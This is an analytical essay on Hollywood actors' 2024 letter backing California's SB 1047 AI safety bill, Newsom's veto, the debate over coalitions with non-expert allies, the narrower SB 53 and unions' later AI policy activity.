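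The two actors were less fair about Newsom's view of the risks, writing that he had claimed the harms were not based in "science and fact". In his veto message, that phrase describes the risk management practices that experts were developing. Newsom wanted regulation to follow scientific evidence, but he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem.

The actors also accused Newsom of "doublespeak" for rejecting a "wait and see" approach while vetoing the bill. He had not used the phrase "wait and see" in his veto message, but he had written that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe. Their complaint about the result was reasonable, because the veto left California without rules of this kind for at least another year. But they went too far in claiming that he was, in effect, against any law to prevent catastrophes until one had happened.

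Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt compared the bill to a seat belt and the industry's arguments to those once made for "forever chemicals". They promised to return "in greater numbers" for the next bill. They did not discuss Newsom's objections about small models or the uses of AI, which were the weakest parts of his veto message.

### Whether the letter had any effect

The letter failed to persuade Newsom to sign, but prediction-market traders expected a veto before he decided, so that failure does not mean the letter had no effect on him. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the bill's chances fell from 46 to 20 percent on the day of his Dreamforce remarks, according to Mowshowitz. While Newsom was still deciding, traders on the play-money site Manifold, in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, gave a 77 percent chance of a veto, a 17 percent chance that he would sign,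 and a 6 percent chance that he would let the bill become law without his signature.

A week before the artists' letter, Polymarket odds implied that the bill would probably fail. If the letter had raised the bill's chances from 20 to 30 percent, that would have been an impressive result for a single letter, but a veto would still have been the most likely outcome. The veto therefore can't show whether the letter had such an effect or none at all. Neither market's figures show how traders reacted to the letter, and even a jump in the odds on 24 September would only have reflected their guesses about what Newsom was thinking.

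Later reporting also does not establish whether Newsom took the letter seriously. Politico called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year" and attributed it to donors, tax revenue, Pelosi and his presidential hopes. The people it quoted on his motives were mostly lobbyists, investors and consultants, who could not know this, and Newsom's office did not say.

The letter may have influenced how Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed with Wiener about the danger, promised to work on new legislation and announced the expert group on the same day, as a governor worried about disappointing the bill's supporters might. But those supporters also included leading scientists, AI company employees and large unions such as the Service Employees International Union, so he would have had reason to placate them even without the letter.

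Wiener saw a benefit for the wider campaign. In his statement on the veto, he wrote that groups "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" had "found their voice" on AI safety, though he had an obvious interest in finding some success in a defeat. The actors stayed involved, at least at first. SAG-AFTRA responded to the veto by calling AI safety regulation "urgent".

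## The dispute over allies who are not technical experts

After the veto of SB 1047, a narrow bill on frontier models, Rob Wiblin asked on X whether people worried about extinction from AI should instead join a "popular front" behind one very large bill. Wiblin is a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has close ties to effective altruism. The larger bill would keep the contents of SB 1047 and add rules to satisfy unions, actors, and critics of disinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. The term "popular front" comes from the 1930s, when liberals, socialists and communists in several countries allied against fascism.

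Wiblin had only asked a question, but other supporters sounded more threatening. Alexander wrote that a common theme in their reactions was that Silicon Valley-friendly moderates had written SB 1047, and anti-tech socialists would write the next bill.

### Ball's objection

Ball answered Wiblin the day after the veto in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought Newsom was wise to reject a bill that tried to do so much at once. But he called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of anyone who wanted technology to improve the world, and he feared that a popular front would ruin the movement.

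His example was the artists. He wrote that "these actors (literal actors) did not know much about catastrophic risk", and that some of them dismissed the possibility and supported the bill anyway. He thought they had a general dislike of technology, so they would support anything that hurt AI. With allies like these, AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause".

Ball also worried about the laws such an alliance would write. He expected them to regulate individual uses of AI, and he thought legislators would define "high stakes" uses so broadly that businesses would have to file paperwork before trying almost anything new. California already required companies bidding for state contracts to document their uses of generative AI. Ball's fear was reasonable, but the actors were not the main source of the danger, since Newsom had just complained in his veto message that SB 1047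 ignored how people used AI.

Ball proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces so that legislators could consider audits of frontier models, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements separately. He expected that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible.

Ball wrote that the popular front "could even work" and that, given public feeling about AI, it might be the easiest path. So he accepted that actors and unions could add political weight. He objected that they did not understand the risk and that they would change what the movement asked for, and either objection could be right without the other.

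### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that "coalition politics doesn't require perfect agreement". He noted that the United States and its European allies had fought the Nazis alongside "some unsavory socialists" and had remained capitalist democracies. The comparison is limited because the wartime allies shared one enemy and could part ways after defeating it, whereas members of a popular front would have to agree on the text of a law, and each would want something in it.

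Alexander's answer to Ball's proposal was better. He argued that Wiener had already weakened the bill a good deal and that the large technology companies had ignored the concessions. He quoted a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise." He asked whether any opponents would really change their minds if the next bill were slightly weaker still, and said it was up to Ball to show that such opponents existed.

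Alexander also thought the left had become easier to work with. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, had written that he used to think most claims about AI were hype but now worried about engineered viruses and autonomous weapons. People in AI safety, who had once worried almost entirely about runaway superintelligence, had also come to worry about bioterrorism and inequality. Alexander suspected that opposing Silicon Valley billionaires had helped, because socialists had previously seen warnings about AI as a form of advertising. He was also pleased by favourable coverage in Jacobin, but admitted that its author, Lovely, was an effective altruist himself.

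### What the actors knew about the risk

At least one performer fits Ball's description fairly well. In a video supporting the bill, which Lovely quoted, the comedian Adam Conover said that a lot of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires who ran the industry were causing "real risks they are not doing enough to prevent". SB 1047 also dealt with dangers other than a robot uprising, and a person can find an uprising absurd and still worry about terrorists using AI to make a virus. Conover may have meant risks of that kind, or deepfakes and lost jobs.

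Other performers fit that description much less well. George, the union board member, told Lovely that he was "not afraid of AI" and only wanted guardrails on it. Astin had written to Newsom about specific provisions, and Gordon-Levitt had been interested in effective altruism for years. The anonymous contact said that many of the supporters had read the whole bill, but this is weaker evidence because the contact was probably helping the campaign.

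Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt's essay for TIME is the best evidence that these two signatories understood the argument. They dismissed the Terminator as fantasy and quoted the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They treated job losses, the harm closest to their own lives, as less alarming than extinction. They also expected AI to bring great benefits to medicine and education, which makes a general dislike of technology unlikely. However, they published the essay after the veto and may have had help with it.

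Ball was therefore right that some of the actors were sceptical of the more dramatic warnings, but he gave no evidence for his description of the whole group. The people quoted here are also a poor sample, because those who knew the most about the bill were the most likely to talk about it. Nobody surveyed the 125 or more signatories, and many may have known little beyond what the letter said.

It is also unclear how much this lack of expertise matters. The artists relied on experts for their letter's account of the risks, and most of the legislators who voted on the bill had to do the same. Non-expert allies are a bigger problem if they help decide what to ask for. They had no opportunity to do so in 2024, because SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill after the legislature had passed it, when nobody could amend it.

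### Whether such allies add political weight

Research on lobbying partly supports the case for a broad coalition. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied coalitions that lobbied on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interests tended to do better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of public attention, but not on obscure issues. Junk attributes this to mixed coalitions signaling broad support, which politicians care about more when voters are watching.

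If Junk's finding also holds in California, the artists' fame and their differences from the bill's other supporters should have worked together, because fame would get voters to watch. But Junk compared coalitions that already existed, so the successful ones may have had other advantages, and a legislature weighing a policy is in a different position from a governor deciding whether to veto a bill. The artists also added less variety than it might seem, because SB 1047 already had the support of scientists, large unions and women's groups, and most of the artists were Democrats. Alexander was most excited by Musk's endorsement, because opponents had tried to present the bill as the work of Democrats who wanted to crush progress, and that description did not fit Musk. Support from mostly Democratic artists could not help answer that objection.

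The best-known estimate of a celebrity endorsement's effect is in Garthwaite and Moore's *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (2013), which estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. It used her magazine's circulation and sales of the books she recommended to measure where she was most popular, and found that Obama did better in those places.

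This is a large effect, but we can learn little from it about SB 1047. Winfrey was unusually influential, and she was helping millions of people choose between two candidates with similar policies. The artists were trying to influence one man, who had heard from both sides for months and knew far more about the bill than most voters. To affect him the way Winfrey affected voters, their letter would first have had to make a large number of Californians care about the bill within five days.

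### SB 53: a narrower bill

Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after the veto. The new bill was much narrower than SB 1047, although Wiblin's suggestion to supporters would have led to a broader one. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
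|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Take reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish a safety framework and follow it; the law sets no standard for its contents |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents |
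| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

This is much closer to what Ball had suggested. Transparency became the centre of the law, and whistleblower protection survived in a weaker form. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener removed audits and protection for contractors from the bill in early September 2025. The audits would not have begun until 2030 anyway. However, Wiener did not split these subjects into separate bills, and SB 53 also included incident reports and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that had been part of SB 1047.

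Ball's advice was probably not the reason. Wiener based SB 53 on the report of the expert group Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, and Newsom would likely have been somewhat embarrassed to reject his own experts' recommendations.

The bill's reception also partly contradicted Alexander, who had doubted that a weaker version would win anyone over. Anthropic now endorsed it outright, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and the California Chamber of Commerce softened its position to "oppose unless amended". But Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had signed a European code of practice or a federal safety agreement, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Alexander was mostly right about the industry,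 but Ball was right that a more modest bill could become law, because Newsom was the opponent who mattered most.

Ball, who had since worked as an AI adviser in the White House, told Transformer that SB 53 was worth doing but would not ease the public's worries about AI. He doubted that the average American would trust AI companies more because they had to disclose how they reduced biological risks. People were more worried about losing their jobs and about chatbots harming teenagers. This is a fair point, but it also supports the popular front he had opposed, since a movement that wants public support has to address the public's worries.

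### Who campaigned for SB 53

Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now usually called Encode), also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Neither the Assembly committee's analysis nor the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists SAG-AFTRA as a supporter, although both list the state's federation of labour unions, the Service Employees International Union and a council of iron workers.

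These lists record organisations, so individual actors may have helped without appearing on them. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) listed "celebrities" among the bill's backers but named none. There is no sign of a second artists' letter. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt had promised in TIME that activists would return in greater numbers for the next such bill, but that does not seem to have happened in Hollywood.

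Children's groups campaigned instead. On 24 September 2025, a year to the day after the artists' letter, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and others joined Encode in a letter asking Newsom to sign. They compared AI with social media, which they said had been allowed to "run unregulated over our children for over a decade" (Encode AI, 2025). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* described a coalition of more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, with Encode as one of its main organisers.

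These groups were not technical experts on catastrophic risk either, and their argument had about as little to do with the bill as SAG-AFTRA's had the year before. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition does not cover a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. The co-sponsors were therefore still following their strategy of recruiting sympathetic outsiders, but from different groups.

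The history of SB 53 counts against Ball's fear that allies without technical expertise would take over the agenda. Several of the children's groups already supported the bill when Wiener was narrowing it, and he did not add their concerns to it. Legislators put rules on children and chatbots into separate bills, one of which Newsom vetoed that October.

### Entertainers and AI safety since 2025

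Some entertainers later supported a much more radical proposal. In October 2025, AI scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it was reliably safe and controllable. Fortune (2025) listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and Meghan. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* also listed Stephen Fry and Kate Bush, and reported more than 1,500 signatories at the time. Grimes, who had signed the artists' letter with Gordon-Levitt, also signed.

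Gizmodo also found the Trump allies Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the list, alongside Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden. Support was therefore not confined to the left. The organisers had kept the statement short to attract as wide a range of people as possible, which also meant that the signatories did not have to agree on much. In the message accompanying his signature, Gordon-Levitt welcomed AI tools that could help cure diseases and complained about AI that imitated humans, groomed children and sold advertising, but he did not mention extinction.

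Gordon-Levitt's later campaigning was largely about children. Early in 2026 he travelled to Utah to testify for H.B. 286, which would make AI companies publish plans for public safety and child protection, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Travels to Utah to Support State's AI Transparency Bill* reported that he introduced himself as a father of three and called himself "a tech enthusiast". The House committee approved the bill unanimously. H.B. 286 resembles SB 53 with child safety added, so it is a small version of the combined bill Wiblin had asked about, although it had a Republican sponsor and nothing for actors or unions.

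The entertainment unions were more active in the dispute over federal preemption, an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on such laws earlier in 2025, but that autumn supporters tried to add one to the annual defence bill. The AFL-CIO (2025), the federation to which SAG-AFTRA belongs, urged House members to reject it. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) also opposed it. When congressional leaders left the moratorium out in December, SAG-AFTRA and ten other arts and media unions thanked them in the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025).

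The eleven unions wrote about deepfakes, discrimination and their members' livelihoods, not biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. But a broad moratorium could have blocked SB 53 along with the replica laws, so for a while the unions were helping to protect an AI safety law that SAG-AFTRA had not visibly campaigned for. Alexander had described this kind of alliance, in which each side has its own reasons.

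The alliance was not very stable. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation that would override state laws, and SAG-AFTRA welcomed it. TheWrap's headline, *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'*, slightly overstates the union's support, since the union used those words about one part of the framework, a call for a law against the abuse of digital replicas. But in the statement as TheWrap quoted it, the union raised no objection to overriding state laws. It may have disliked the override but decided not to endanger a replica law it had wanted for years.

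The NO FAKES Act concerns performers' likenesses, not catastrophic risk, but SAG-AFTRA's campaign for it gives an idea of the union's priorities. An open letter supporting the act had 16,000 signatures in June 2026 (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026). The same month Astin, by then the union's president, joined the AFL-CIO's executive council. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), the union's delegates at the federation's convention spoke for both the NO FAKES Act and a resolution on global AI standards.

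Some people who write about AI safety have since concluded that the movement needed more allies without technical expertise, and needed them earlier. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticised a technical community for "sounding the alarm before building a broadly-appealing coalition", and argued that carefully hedged demands about superintelligence could draw only a limited number of people to protests. Others still fear that people who agree on a slogan for different reasons will disagree about legislation.

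SAG-AFTRA's response to a new round of warnings suggests that the second group has a point. In 2024, the union's leaders signed a letter saying that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction. In September 2026, The Verge asked Hollywood studios and unions what they thought when AI researchers were talking openly about human extinction and the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. SAG-AFTRA was one of the two unions that replied. In the extract reposted in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026), the reporter wrote that entertainment unions were urging the public to "stay focused on what's already happening".
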